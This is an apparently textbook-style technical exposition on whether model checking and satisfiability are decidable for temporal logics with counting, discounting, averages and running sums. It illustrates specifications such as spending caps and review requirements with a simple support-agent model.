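Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn proved that satisfiability over finite sequences is undecidable for a logic with past-majority in which F is the only temporal operator. G is available as ¬F¬, but X and U are not.

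In the previous section, the arrows of the graph ensured that each line of the program led to the right next line. Satisfiability involves no graph, so the formula itself has to link each step to the next. This would be easy with X, but X is not available here, so the proof uses counting instead.

We number the positions from 0, so that exactly p positions come before position p. Let Half φ stand for PM φ ∧ PM ¬φ, which means φ held on exactly half of the earlier positions. Half φ can only be true at even positions, because an odd number of positions cannot be split in half.

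The sequence must alternate between two labels, *white* and *shadow*. This formula forces it to do so:

white ∧ G(white ↔ ¬shadow) ∧ G(white → F shadow) ∧ G(white ↔ Half white)

At an odd position, Half white is false, so the last clause makes the position a shadow. At an even position, if the labels have alternated so far, exactly half of the earlier positions are white, so the last clause makes this one white. The labels therefore alternate to the end. The third clause ensures that the sequence ends with a shadow, so every white position has a shadow directly after it.

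Next, each shadow must carry a copy of the labels on the white position before it. Let a be a label for white positions and a′ its copy for shadows. The formula for this is

G(white → Half((white ∧ a) ∨ (shadow ∧ ¬a′)))

Before a white position p there are p/2 white positions and p/2 shadows. If A of the white positions carry a, and A′ of the shadows carry a′, the formula in brackets holds at A + (p/2 − A′) of these p positions. Half requires this number to be p/2, so A = A′. Since the two counts agree at every white position, each white position before the last carries a exactly when its shadow carries a′. No white position follows the final pair, so a separate clause compares its two members. This clause identifies the last position as the one with only shadows ahead of it.

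With these copies, a formula can compare how often two different labels a and b have occurred on white positions:

Half((white ∧ a) ∨ (shadow ∧ ¬b′))

If b has occurred B times on white positions, then b′ has occurred B times on shadows, so the formula in brackets holds on A + (p/2 − B) earlier positions. This number equals p/2 exactly when A = B.

Here is an example with the labels + and −:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
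|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | white | shadow | white | shadow | white | shadow | white | shadow | white |
| Label | + | +′ | + | +′ | − | −′ | − | −′ | … |

Before position 8, there are two white positions with + and two shadows without −′. Together they make up four of the eight earlier positions, so the equal-count formula is true, which is correct because + and − have each occurred twice. Before position 6, the same two groups make up four of the six earlier positions, so the formula is false, which is correct after two pluses and one minus.

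The rest of the proof describes a run of a two-counter machine. Each white position stands for one step of the machine and carries six labels. They give the line the machine leaves, the line it enters, whether each counter is zero or positive beforehand, and whether the step adds 1 to each counter, subtracts 1 or leaves it alone. The proof assumes that no step leads from a line to itself or back to the starting line. The formula then imposes these conditions:

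- The first white position leaves the starting line with both counters at zero.
- The six labels on every white position match an instruction of the machine.
- For every line q except the starting line, each white position either leaves q or has equally many "enters q" and "leaves q" labels before it.
- A white position carries "x is zero" exactly when equally many additions to x and subtractions from x come before it. The same applies to y.
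- Some step enters the line whose reachability is in question.

The condition about entering and leaving lines replaces X. Suppose one step enters q but the next step leaves some other line. The step that entered q did not also leave q, so "enters q" and "leaves q" had occurred equally often before it, say k times each. After it, "enters q" has occurred k + 1 times and "leaves q" only k times. The next step does not leave q either, so the condition requires equal counts and fails. A sequence that satisfies the whole formula must therefore continue from the line it has just entered.

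The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine reaches the chosen line. No algorithm can decide in general whether it does, so satisfiability is undecidable. Model checking is also undecidable. A structure with one state for every possible set of labels, and arrows between all states, can produce any sequence, so it has a run that satisfies a formula exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

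In the previous section, a single F and exact tests of averages were enough to make model checking undecidable. The new result is that satisfiability is undecidable too, so no algorithm can always determine whether a list of "most of the time" requirements contradicts itself.

The most-frequent-letter operator (MFL) allows almost the same proof. White and shadow each label half of the positions before any even position, and an additional clause prevents any other label from becoming more frequent. A label is then among the most frequent ones at an even position exactly when it has labelled half of the earlier positions, so MFL can replace Half. MFL applies only to single labels, so each compound formula needs a new label that marks where it holds, and this label must never cover more than half of the past. A label for the formula used to test a counter would break this rule whenever the counter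 is positive, so Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn label the positions where that formula is false. The test keeps its meaning because a formula is true at half of the past positions exactly when it is false at half of them.

They also transferred the proof to first-order logic with two variables and a quantifier for "at least half of all positions".

Removing F and keeping only X makes the problems NP-complete. A formula with d nested Xs depends on only the first d + 1 positions, so it is easy to check but nearly useless for long runs. Milder restrictions also restore decidability. One is to ban the negation of percentage operators. Another is to allow at most one simple loop through each state, as *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures* (Decker, Habermehl and colleagues, 2017) shows.

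### The faulty proof for frequency LTL

In 2012 Bollig and colleagues stated that satisfiability for LTL with frequency-until is undecidable and supported this with a translation of two-counter machines, but no correct proof was published for another eight years. They also described a decidable fragment that can express more than plain LTL.

The translation was wrong. Bouyer and colleagues discussed the error in 2014 and said the proof could be repaired. In 2020 Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn called the original proof "bugged" and noted that no correction had appeared. They presented their own proof as valid and its result as stronger, because it uses neither X nor U. But their operators look back over finite sequences, while frequency-until looks forwards over infinite ones, so the original theorem still needed its own proof.

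In October 2020, Bollig, Decker and Leucker published *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, which confirmed that the translation in their 2012 proof was flawed but that the theorem is true: frequency LTL is undecidable. The erratum gives a corrected proof and is the place to start for anyone who wants to check or extend it.

### Counting up to a limit

A logic can include counting constraints on events and remain decidable. Laroussinie and colleagues allow constraints such as 2·#refund + #voucher ≤ 10, with positive whole-number coefficients, and any combination of them with "and", "or" and "not".

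These constraints are decidable because their outcome becomes fixed after enough events. In F[#voucher ≤ 5] review, each voucher reduces the number still permitted by one, and after a sixth voucher the constraint stays false. An "at least" constraint stays true once it becomes true. A finite automaton therefore needs to track only finitely many remaining amounts for each constraint.

Every formula of this logic therefore has an equivalent in plain LTL, but counting constraints are shorter. Suppose a formula requires that at some point the agent gives 1,000 answers without a review in between. With a counting constraint the formula fits on one line, but any equivalent LTL formula must nest temporal operators at least 999 deep.

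The shorter notation makes checking harder. Satisfiability and model checking are EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm may need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The hardness proof uses equality constraints, which let a formula refer to the position exactly 2ⁿ steps ahead with a number of only n + 1 binary digits, and so compare neighbouring snapshots of an exponentially large memory. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, as for plain LTL, if each constraint uses either only upper bounds or only lower bounds, joined by "and".

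Laroussinie and colleagues proved that both problems become undecidable when constraints can subtract one count from another, even if each constraint contains only one comparison. The truth value of a constraint such as #answer − #voucher ≥ 1 never becomes fixed, because the difference can fall below the limit and rise above it again any number of times.

The proof encodes the program in the graph, as in the previous section, and uses a version of the formula F(¬Proper ∨ halt) in which differences of counts replace running sums.

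Single differences are still easy to handle in the CTL version of counting constraints, and model checking with them takes polynomial time. As with the EF formulas in the previous section, separate constraints can concern different runs.

A specification writer can therefore require "at most five vouchers before the next review" without losing decidability. The requirement "no more vouchers than answers before the next review" also involves only counting, but it belongs to a logic that is undecidable in general.

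### Averages of truth values

The operator ⊕ belongs to a line of research on logics whose formulas have degrees of truth. *Formalizing and Reasoning about Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2013) defines a version of LTL in which a formula's value lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well a run meets the specification. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The logic may also contain other functions of truth values, including ⊕.

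Model checking remains decidable with averaging here because a formula can have only finitely many values. Basic facts have the value 0 or 1, so ok ⊕ G ok can have only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and a formula with two nested averages has values that are multiples of 1/4. The temporal operators only select the largest or smallest of the values that occur along the run. The condition that a formula reaches a threshold can therefore be expressed in ordinary LTL. For example, ok ⊕ G ok is at least 1/2 exactly when ok ∨ G ok is true. Model checking for this logic with ⊕ is in PSPACE.

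*Discounting* gives formulas infinitely many possible values. A discounting function η assigns each delay a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights strictly decrease and approach 0 as the delay grows. With η(i) = 1/2ⁱ, the formula F_η review has the value 1 if a review happens now, 1/2 if the next one is one step away, and 1/8 if it is three steps away. The discounting until, U_η, reduces the values of both its parts in the same way.

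Threshold questions also remain decidable with discounting alone. If the threshold is 0.01 and the weight is 1/2ⁱ, a review more than six steps away cannot raise the value of F_η review above the threshold. In general, Almagor and colleagues show that for a given threshold, a finite automaton needs to distinguish only finitely many discounted values. With exponential weights, model checking stays in PSPACE.

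The combination of ⊕ with even one discounting function is undecidable, because it makes it possible to compare two counts exactly. Suppose a run begins with i steps labelled a, followed by j steps labelled b. The formula

CountA = a U_η ¬a

has the value η(i), because the first step without a comes after a delay of i. In the same way,

CountB = a U (b U_η ¬b)

has the value η(j). The comparison is

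(CountA ⊕ ¬CountB) ∧ (¬CountA ⊕ CountB)

and its value is

min( (η(i) + 1 − η(j))/2, (1 − η(i) + η(j))/2 ) = 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2.

Since η is strictly decreasing, different counts have different weights, so the value is 1/2 exactly when i = j and is lower otherwise. With η(i) = 1/2ⁱ, two a's and two b's give 0.5, and two a's and three b's give 0.4375.

Almagor and colleagues write a run of a two-counter machine as a sequence of snapshots, each made up of the line number, an x for each unit in the first counter, a y for each unit in the second, and a separator. The addition program from the earlier sections, started with x = 1 and y = 0, becomes 1x#2x#3#4y#1y#5y#. Ordinary LTL can check that the line numbers follow one another correctly, and comparisons like the one above check that each counter changes by the right amount. For a program that empties both counters before it halts, some sequence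 reaches the value 1/2 if and only if the program halts.

However, a mistake in a large counter is hard to detect. If a run has 21 x's where there should be 20, the value is only 2⁻²² below 1/2. The values of runs of a machine that never halts can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1/2 if the mistake comes late enough. For model checking, Almagor and colleagues had to add another formula whose value also depends on the size of the counters, and balance it against the penalty for a mistake.

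Some functions of truth values do not cause this problem. Multiplying a formula's value by a constant, for example to make a slow response worth two thirds of a prompt one, keeps the logic with discounting decidable. Averaging two values also causes no problem in a version of CTL with discounting, where model checking takes polynomial time.

### Approximate values

If exact thresholds cause the trouble, a tool can instead look for an answer that is correct to within a small margin, and this works for ⊕ with discounting. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) gives an algorithm that takes a structure, a formula and a margin, and finds a run whose value is within that margin of the best possible value. The algorithm also accepts other functions of truth values, provided they are continuous and never fall when their inputs rise. In tests of a prototype,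 formulas with averages required substantially more computation.

The algorithm relies on an *event horizon*, the point after which the weight of future events is below the margin. Later events cannot make a relevant difference, so the algorithm only needs to examine a finite part of the run. The mistakes in large counters that made the exact problem undecidable are too small to affect the result.

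Bouyer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute, or even approximate, the value of a formula in their logic of averages over time.

An averaging until can compare counts much as Half does. If the label *end* occurs at only one later step, the value of a Uavg end is the fraction of steps before it that are labelled a. The value of (a Uavg end) ∧ (¬a Uavg end) is the smaller of the fractions for a and ¬a, so it is 1/2 exactly when a holds on half of the steps. With 499 a's in 1,000 steps, the value is 0.499.

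This test alone could not rule out approximation, because in a long enough stretch a miscount by one changes the value by less than any given margin, as it does with discounting. A translation from counter machines rules out approximate algorithms only if the values for halting and non-halting machines always differ by at least a known amount.

Long-run averages can produce large differences of this kind because late steps count as much as early ones. Suppose a run simulates a machine and carries the label *halted* at every step after the machine stops. The long-run average of *halted* is 1 if the machine stops, even after a billion steps, and 0 if it never does. With the discount 1/2ⁱ, an event a billion steps away would add almost nothing to the value. The label does not show that the simulation was correct, so a full proof also has to prevent runs with miscounts from scoring almost as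 well as correct ones.

The event horizon has no counterpart for long-run averages, because a finite beginning of a run does not affect them. An algorithm would need another way to account for the whole infinite run.

LTLlim also uses long-run averages but is decidable. It averages only variables whose values are fixed in the states of the structure. In the logic of Bouyer and colleagues, a formula can average the values of other formulas, which may also contain averages over stretches of the run.

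## Running totals that can be checked: invariants, caps and reserves

Running totals make CTL and LTL undecidable because a formula can test several unbounded totals exactly at every moment of one chosen run. Many practical requirements need less than that. An *invariant* must hold at every moment of every run, such as "the share of actions within policy never falls below 95 per cent". A *cap* limits a quantity that never decreases, such as total spending. A *reserve* is a stock that the system cannot overdraw, such as a prepaid balance. Algorithms can check all three, for different reasons and with different limits.

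### From an invariant to a statement about counts

EFΣ, the logic limited to EF, AG, EX and AX, can express invariants. Boker and colleagues translate an EFΣ formula and a structure into one sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which is true exactly when the structure satisfies the formula. One of their own examples is nearly the same as this requirement for the support agent:

AG(Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Sum(credit) ≥ 0)

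The translation first moves the numbers from the states to the arrows. It adds a state *start* with a single arrow to *review*, and gives each arrow the values of the state it leads to. It also turns the average into a sum, as before, and multiplies by 20 to get whole numbers. In the resulting *policy balance*, an action within policy adds 1 and any other action subtracts 19. The variables x₁ to x₁₀ count how many times a finite path uses each arrow.

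| Count | Arrow | credit | policy balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | start → review | +3 | +1 |
| x₂ | review → answer | −1 | +1 |
| x₃ | answer → answer | −1 | +1 |
| x₄ | answer → refund | −1 | +1 |
| x₅ | answer → voucher | −1 | −19 |
| x₆ | answer → review | +3 | +1 |
| x₇ | refund → answer | −1 | +1 |
| x₈ | refund → review | +3 | +1 |
| x₉ | voucher → voucher | −1 | −19 |
| x₁₀ | voucher → review | +3 | +1 |

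At the end of a path, the two totals are

C = 3(x₁ + x₆ + x₈ + x₁₀) − (x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₇ + x₉)

P = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈ + x₁₀) − 19(x₅ + x₉)

Ten arbitrary numbers do not always describe a path, so the translation adds a formula Path(start, t, x₁, …, x₁₀), which is true if they describe a path from *start* to the state t. The formula sets two conditions. The path must enter each state as often as it leaves it, except for one extra exit from *start* and one extra entry into t. Every arrow in use must be reachable from *start* through other arrows in use. A loop enters and leaves its state equally often, so without the second condition, x₉ = 7 could add seven vouchers to a path that never reaches *voucher*. By a theorem that goes back to Leonhard Euler, any counts that meet both conditions describe some path.

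Both conditions need only addition. For the second, we can give each state on the path a number, with 0 for *start*, and require every other state to have an arrow in use leading to it from a state with a lower number. A constraint is easy to leave out here. *BPPChecker* (2021) reports that an earlier formula of this type, for context-free grammars, had too few constraints until another researcher corrected it.

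Since AG φ is equivalent to ¬EF¬φ, the whole requirement becomes

¬∃t, x₁, …, x₁₀ ( Path(start, t, x₁, …, x₁₀) ∧ (C < 0 ∨ P < 0) )

This sentence is false for the support agent. The counts x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 describe a review followed by four answers, with C = −1. The counts x₁ = x₂ = x₅ = 1 describe a path with a voucher at the third step, with P = −17.

The counts are enough for EF and AG, because the total at one moment depends only on how often the path has used each arrow. EG also requires the totals at all earlier and later moments of the same run, which depend on the order of the steps, and the counts do not record that order.

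Nested formulas get a new set of counts for each operator. For example, AG EF(Sum(credit) ≥ 10) means that the agent can always reach a credit of at least 10, whatever it has done before. The agent satisfies this formula, since alternating reviews and answers adds 2 to its credit each time. In Presburger arithmetic, the formula becomes "for all counts x of a path from *start* to a state s, there are counts y of a path from s to a state t such that the credit from x and y together is at least 10". Because the inner statement includes the history as x, the algorithm does not have to label each state with the formulas that are true there. EX works like EF, except that the new counts must add up to 1.

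### Which LTL formulas are invariants

As with Sum(credit) ≥ 0 earlier, EFΣ can express the LTL formula G A as AG A whenever A combines facts and assertions about sums using only "and", "or" and "not".

EFΣ cannot express "every run eventually satisfies A", because this is equivalent to ¬EG¬A and EFΣ has no EG operator. The closest EFΣ formula, AG EF A, only requires that A always remain possible. For example, the agent satisfies AG EF(Sum(credit) ≥ 10), but some of its runs never reach a credit of 10.

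A deadline can often replace the eventuality. "Whenever the credit is negative, a review comes within two steps" belongs to EFΣ:

AG(Sum(credit) < 0 → (review ∨ AX(review ∨ AX review)))

A formula can contain an eventuality and still be checked if the eventuality contains no sums. Whether AF review is true depends only on the agent's current state, so the ordinary CTL algorithm can mark the states where it holds. The method for EFΣ can then check AG(Sum(credit) < 0 → AF review) by treating the mark as an atomic proposition.

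Boker and colleagues also allow a *fairness condition*, an assumption that runs visit certain states infinitely often. An algorithm can delete the states from which no fair run starts and then ignore the condition, because EF concerns the beginning of a run, while fairness concerns only the infinite remainder. Adding a fairness condition therefore rarely makes a failed invariant hold. For example, even if we assume that reviews never stop coming, the support agent still violates its credit rule, because it can give four answers before the next review.

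### The cost of checking EFΣ

For a structure with n arrows and a formula of length l with d nested EF operators, Boker and colleagues give a time bound of the form

2^(2^((n·l)^O(d)))

This is triply exponential if the nesting can grow with the formula, and doubly exponential for any fixed depth.

The general problem is not much easier than this bound suggests, because every Presburger sentence can be translated back into EFΣ. Each variable becomes a state with a loop, and going round the loop m times gives the variable the value m. "There exists" becomes EF. For example, "there is a number x that is not twice any number y" becomes

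EF(b₁ ∧ ¬EF(b₂ ∧ Sum(v₁) − 2·Sum(v₂) = 0))

where v₁ and v₂ count the rounds in the two loops, and b₁ and b₂ mark the exits from them. Model checking is therefore as hard as deciding Presburger arithmetic, and in particular 2NEXPTIME-hard. In other words, it is at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm with the ability to guess can solve in doubly exponential time.

These bounds come from deep nesting, which a typical invariant doesn't have. If A contains no temporal operators, a violation of AG A is a solution of a formula whose quantifiers are all "there exists". Finding one is a problem in NP, and SMT solvers, which search for solutions of logical and arithmetical constraints, are good at it. *BPPChecker* uses this method for EF formulas about processes that can start further processes. For EG formulas, it searches only runs up to a chosen number of steps.

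### Average waiting times

Sum and Avg cover every step since the start of the run, but a specification may need an average over only certain steps. Boker and colleagues therefore add *controlled accumulation* to EFΣ. The expression cAvg(u, r₁, v, r₂) is a fraction whose numerator adds up u over the moments when the history so far matches the regular expression r₁, and whose denominator adds up v over the moments when it matches r₂.

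Their main example is the average wait between a request and a grant. This is the number of steps at which a request is still waiting, divided by the number of steps at which a wait begins. For the support agent, if a forbidden voucher counts as the request and a review as the grant, this average measures how long violations go unreviewed.

Here is one run, with the running total for the requirement "the average wait is at most 2". Each waiting step adds 1 to the total, and each new wait subtracts 2.

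| Step | State | Waiting | Wait begins | Average wait so far | Value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | review | no | no | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | answer | no | no | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | voucher | yes | yes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | voucher | yes | no | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | review | no | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | answer | no | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | voucher | yes | yes | 3/2 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | review | no | no | 3/2 | 0 | −1 |

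The average is at most 2 exactly when the running sum is at most 0, because both conditions mean that the number of waiting steps is at most twice the number of waits. Two small finite automata running alongside the agent track whether a wait is in progress or has just begun. The requirement is then an ordinary assertion about a sum, so EFΣ remains decidable. As with the simpler average, the conversion works only because 2 is a constant.

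Comparing two such averages makes the logic undecidable. Suppose premium customers must not wait longer on average than others. If W₁ and W₂ are the total waits of the two groups and N₁ and N₂ the numbers of waits, this means W₁/N₁ ≤ W₂/N₂, or W₁·N₂ ≤ W₂·N₁. Each side multiplies two counts that depend on the run, which Presburger arithmetic does not allow.

The proof uses a variable *one* that is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so that Sum(one) is always 1. If Sum(x) is not zero, then

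Sum(z)/Sum(x) = Sum(y)/Sum(one) exactly when Sum(z) = Sum(x)·Sum(y).

Together with the translation of Presburger sentences into EFΣ, this expresses the whole theory of addition and multiplication, which is undecidable. Forbidding nesting would not help, because a single EF is enough to express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can determine whether such a solution exists.

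A specification writer can avoid the problem by giving each group its own fixed limit, such as an average wait of at most 3 steps. An algorithm can check these limits, but they do not guarantee equal treatment.

### Caps and saturating counters

EFΣ does not allow "eventually" or "until" to depend on a total. For a quantity that never decreases, a different method supports all of LTL and CTL.

The agent's total spending can't go down, because *spend* is 0, 1 or 2 at every step. To check the total against a cap of 100, a counter needs only the values from 0 to 101, where 101 means "over the cap". At each step it changes from c to min(c + *spend*, 101). Once this *saturating* counter reaches 101, it no longer records the exact total, but "over the cap" stays correct because the total can't return to 100 or less.

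Combining the 102 counter values with the agent's 4 states gives 408 states. The agent can reach 405 of them, all except *refund* with a total of 0 or 1 and *voucher* with a total of 0. In this larger graph, the current state determines whether any comparison of spending with a constant up to 100 is true. LTL can therefore express "the agent eventually uses up its budget" as F(Sum(spend) ≥ 100), although EFΣ cannot express it.

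Capping a quantity at B multiplies the number of states by up to B + 2. Three quantities, each capped at 100, give the four-state agent up to 4·102³ = 4,244,832 states. Measuring money in cents instead of whole dollars raises its factor from 102 to 10,002. The memory needed grows much more slowly, because a checker can generate states as it needs them, and each counter up to 101 takes seven bits.

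The counter may also return to zero at certain events, which gives limits such as "at most 20 spent between two reviews".

The method fails for a quantity that can fall. If the agent's credit rises to 103, a counter that stops at 100 is 3 too low, and after 102 unreviewed actions it is at −2 while the real credit is 1. However, the counter is never higher than the real credit, so if it always stays at 0 or above, the real credit does too. This check is sound but incomplete. A company could adopt the counter as its rule, so that credit above 100 expires, which would make the check exact.

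Allowing comparisons between two growing totals also makes the logic undecidable, for the same reason that differences of counts make LTL with counting constraints undecidable.

### Reserves that cannot go below zero

Suppose a guard in the agent's software blocks any unreviewed action that would make the agent's credit negative. After its initial review, the agent can take three unreviewed actions and must then stop for another review. Alternating reviews and answers still adds 2 each time, so credit has no upper limit and a finite graph cannot store it. The structure is also no longer a quantitative Kripke structure, because the total now determines which steps are possible.

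Computer scientists call such a structure a *vector addition system with states*. Its arrows add to or subtract from one or more counters, and a step is possible only if no counter becomes negative. In *When Model-Checking Freeze LTL over Counter Machines Becomes Decidable*, Demri and Sangnier (2010) describe these systems as counter machines without zero tests and note that they are equivalent to Petri nets. In a Petri net, the amount in each reserve is a number of tokens.

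Counting arrows is no longer enough, because the order of the steps matters. An agent with an empty reserve can earn credit and then spend it, but it can't spend first and earn later. *The General Vector Addition System Reachability Problem by Presburger Inductive Invariants* (2010) reports the known result that, for systems without a graph of states, Presburger arithmetic can describe the reachable values if there are at most five counters, but not always if there are six. An algorithm can still determine whether the system can reach a given combination of values, but the methods are much harder.

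LTL does remain decidable for these systems if its formulas mention only the labels of the steps, such as *review* or *refund*, and not the totals. Javier Esparza proved this in the 1990s. The argument begins like ordinary LTL model checking:

1. Translate the negation of the formula into a finite automaton on infinite sequences, which accepts a run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often.
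2. Run the automaton alongside the system. This only adds finitely many states, so the combination is again a vector addition system with states.
3. Look for a finite run that visits the same accepting state twice, with no counter lower the second time.

As in the energy problem, the system can then repeat the part between the two visits forever. By Dickson's lemma, every infinite run with infinitely many accepting visits contains such a pair. The search can stop because the size of the system bounds the length of the shortest run with such a pair. Peter Habermehl later showed that the memory needed is exponential in the size of the Petri net but only polynomial in the length of the formula.

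The method confirms that the guarded agent satisfies GF review, which requires reviews to keep occurring forever. Each step without a review uses one unit of credit, so the credit would eventually run out if reviews stopped. The original agent violates the formula.

One can also leave the agent unguarded and write the reserve into the specification as a condition:

G(Sum(credit) ≥ 0) → GF review

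This formula belongs to LTL with running sums, which is undecidable, but an algorithm can check any formula of this form. The condition may contain several reserves, and any plain LTL formula may follow the arrow.

The condition may also require a minimum at certain steps, for example a credit of at least 2 at every refund. The system can simulate this by subtracting 2 and adding it back. But it cannot simulate a maximum. If formulas can also require a reserve to be empty at certain steps, they can express the zero tests of a two-counter machine, which makes LTL undecidable again.

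Formulas that test totals are easier to check when a system can change its totals by arbitrarily small amounts. *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems* (Blondin, Offtermatt and Sansfaçon-Buchanan, 2023) studies systems that switch freely between finitely many modes, each of which changes real-valued quantities at a constant rate. Formulas can refer to *zones*, which are sets of values defined by linear inequalities. An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether some run always stays in one zone and visits each of several others infinitely often. But the problem becomes undecidable if formulas can use until, even as the only operator, or G combined with "or". The proof encodes Petri nets with *inhibitor arcs*, which test whether a count is zero.

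### Later answers to the open questions of 2014

Boker and colleagues left two questions open in 2014. The first concerns adding EGF ("again and again") or EFG ("forever from some point on") to EFΣ, and the second concerns restricting the larger logics to one numeric variable. No later paper seems to answer the first question explicitly, but known results and short arguments settle it.

EGF can be added. Let a *configuration* be a state of the structure together with the current totals. Presburger arithmetic can express, by counting arrows, that one configuration leads to another. EGF A is true if there is an infinite sequence of configurations that satisfy A, each of which leads to the next. If a configuration repeats, the structure can loop forever, and an ordinary Presburger formula can express this. Otherwise the configurations are all different, and each leads to all the later ones.

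A *Ramsey quantifier* expresses this second case, the existence of an infinite sequence in which a given relation holds between each element and every later one. *Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (Bergsträsser, Ganardi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to replace it with ordinary quantifiers. For whole numbers, if a suitable infinite sequence exists, then one exists among the vectors a + d, a + 2d, a + 3d, ... for some vectors a and d. A formula therefore only needs to describe these two vectors instead of infinitely many.

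For example, can the agent make infinitely many refunds at which Sum(credit) ≥ 2·Sum(spend)? No configuration can repeat, because each refund raises the total spending. But the agent can go through review and answer three times, pay a refund, and start over. Each round adds 5 to its credit and 2 to its spending, so d = (5, 2) and the condition holds at every refund.

The result is again a Presburger formula, so EGF can be nested with EF, EX and negation. *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (To and Libkin, 2009) had already described another method. If an algorithm can construct an automaton that recognises which configurations lead to which, then another algorithm can find all configurations from which some run visits a given set infinitely often. Presburger relations have such automata, which read the numbers digit by digit.

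In *Fast Ramsey Quantifier Elimination in LIRA (with applications to liveness checking)*, Lichtner, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2025) combined their program for eliminating Ramsey quantifiers with an existing tool for integer counter systems. They tested the combined tool on eight examples, including five cache protocols, and each took less than three minutes in total.

EFG makes the logic undecidable. The earlier translation of two-counter machines failed for EFG because the operator ignores early mistakes, but a program that keeps restarting removes this difficulty. Given a two-counter machine M, build a machine M′ with two more counters, a budget and a store, which repeats these steps:

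1. Set the counters of M to zero.
2. Run M from its first line, moving one unit from the budget to the store before each command. If M halts, halt too.
3. When the budget is empty, move the store back into the budget, add 1, and return to step 1.

If M runs forever, so does M′. If M halts, M′ halts whatever values its counters start with, because every round is finite and the budget eventually becomes large enough for M to finish. In that case, a run that makes mistakes up to some point still cannot continue correctly forever. The formula EFG(Proper ∧ ¬halt) is therefore true exactly when M runs forever, provided Proper covers all four counters and forbids negative totals.

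As a result, an algorithm can decide whether every run satisfies "from some point on, the average stays at 0.95 or above", because a violation is a run on which the average falls below 0.95 again and again. No algorithm can decide in general whether every run satisfies "again and again, both totals are at least 0", because a violation has the form EFG: a run on which, from some point on, at least one total is negative at every step.

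For one numeric variable, decidability depends on whether formulas use sums or averages. With sums, CTL is decidable by results on *one-counter automata*, which are finite graphs with a single non-negative counter that the system can test for zero. To represent the agent's credit in such an automaton, the states store small totals and the sign of large ones, and the counter records how far a large total lies beyond the stored range. If a formula compares the credit only with constants in that range, the state determines the result of each comparison. The translation also handles steps of more than 1, because the counter can measure the distance in larger units and the state can store the remainder.

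*Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) shows that an algorithm can check CTL on one-counter automata because, above a certain threshold, a formula's truth depends only on the remainder when the counter is divided by a fixed period. In *Synchronized CTL over One-Counter Automata*, Almagor, Assa and Boker (2023) use this to build an ordinary Kripke structure that satisfies the same formula. For an automaton with k states, threshold t and period p, the structure has k·(t + p) states. Its counter works like a saturating one, but jumps back by one period instead of stopping at the top, so it also works for totals that fall. CTL model checking on one-counter automata is PSPACE-complete.

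Restricting a logic with averages to one variable is not enough to make it decidable, as Bouyer, Gardy and Markey showed for structures with a single weight.

Decidability with one sum also depends on comparing that sum only with constants. *Freeze LTL* can store the current value of a counter and compare it with a later one, as in "the credit returns to its level at the last review". *Model checking memoryful linear-time logics over one-counter automata* (2008) proves that this logic is undecidable on one-counter automata, even if a formula can store only one value at a time. *Model Checking Flat Freeze LTL on One-Counter Automata* (Lechner, Mayr and colleagues, 2016) proves that it is decidable for *flat* formulas, which can store a value only in certain places inside an "until".

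## Long-run averages over whole runs: an extension of LTL that stays decidable

Boker and colleagues proved that model checking is decidable for LTLlim, which extends LTL with assertions about the limit averages LimInfAvg(v) and LimSupAvg(v). An infinite run has only one value for each of these, so there is no new value to test at each step. LTL with running averages is undecidable because a formula can test an average at every step of a run.

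An LTLlim formula may contain LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c or LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c wherever an LTL formula may contain a fact. Negation and a change of sign supply the other comparisons. For example, LimSupAvg(v) ≤ c is equivalent to LimInfAvg(−v) ≥ −c. For the support agent, one such formula is

GF review → (LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 ∧ LimSupAvg(spend) ≤ 0.5)

It means that if reviews never stop coming, then in the long run at least 95 per cent of actions are within policy and the agent spends at most 0.5 a step on average. The bounds have to be constants, because LTLlim has no assertion that compares the limit averages of two variables. *Mean-payoff Automaton Expressions* (2010) gives a method that also handles linear constraints between several such averages.

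### One truth value for the whole run

A finite beginning has no effect on a limit average, so both limit averages are the same for a run and for every suffix of it. If LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.95 is true at one step of a run, it is true at every step, and putting F, G or X in front of it does not change its truth value.

This makes it possible to pull the assertions out of the temporal formula. Let A stand for LimInfAvg(credit) ≥ 0 and B for LimSupAvg(spend) ≥ 1, and take the formula

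(ok ∨ A) U (review ∨ B)

On any given run, A and B are each either true throughout or false throughout. Replacing them by their truth values leaves a plain LTL formula:

| A | B | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| false | true | true |
| true | false | F review |
| false | false | ok U review |

The original formula is therefore equivalent to B ∨ (A ∧ F review) ∨ (ok U review), in which no temporal operator applies to an average. A formula with n assertions yields at most 2ⁿ such cases. The replacement doesn't work for running averages, because Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95 can be true at one step and false at the next.

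### From the formula to a graph

To check whether every run of a structure satisfies an LTLlim formula, the algorithm of Boker and colleagues looks for a run that violates it:

1. Negate the formula and split the result into at most 2ⁿ cases. Each case consists of a list of limit-average conditions and a plain LTL formula.
2. Translate the LTL formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite automaton on infinite sequences that accepts a run if it visits certain accepting states infinitely often.
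3. Form the product of the structure and the automaton. Its states are pairs, one part from each, and every pair keeps the numbers of the structure's state.
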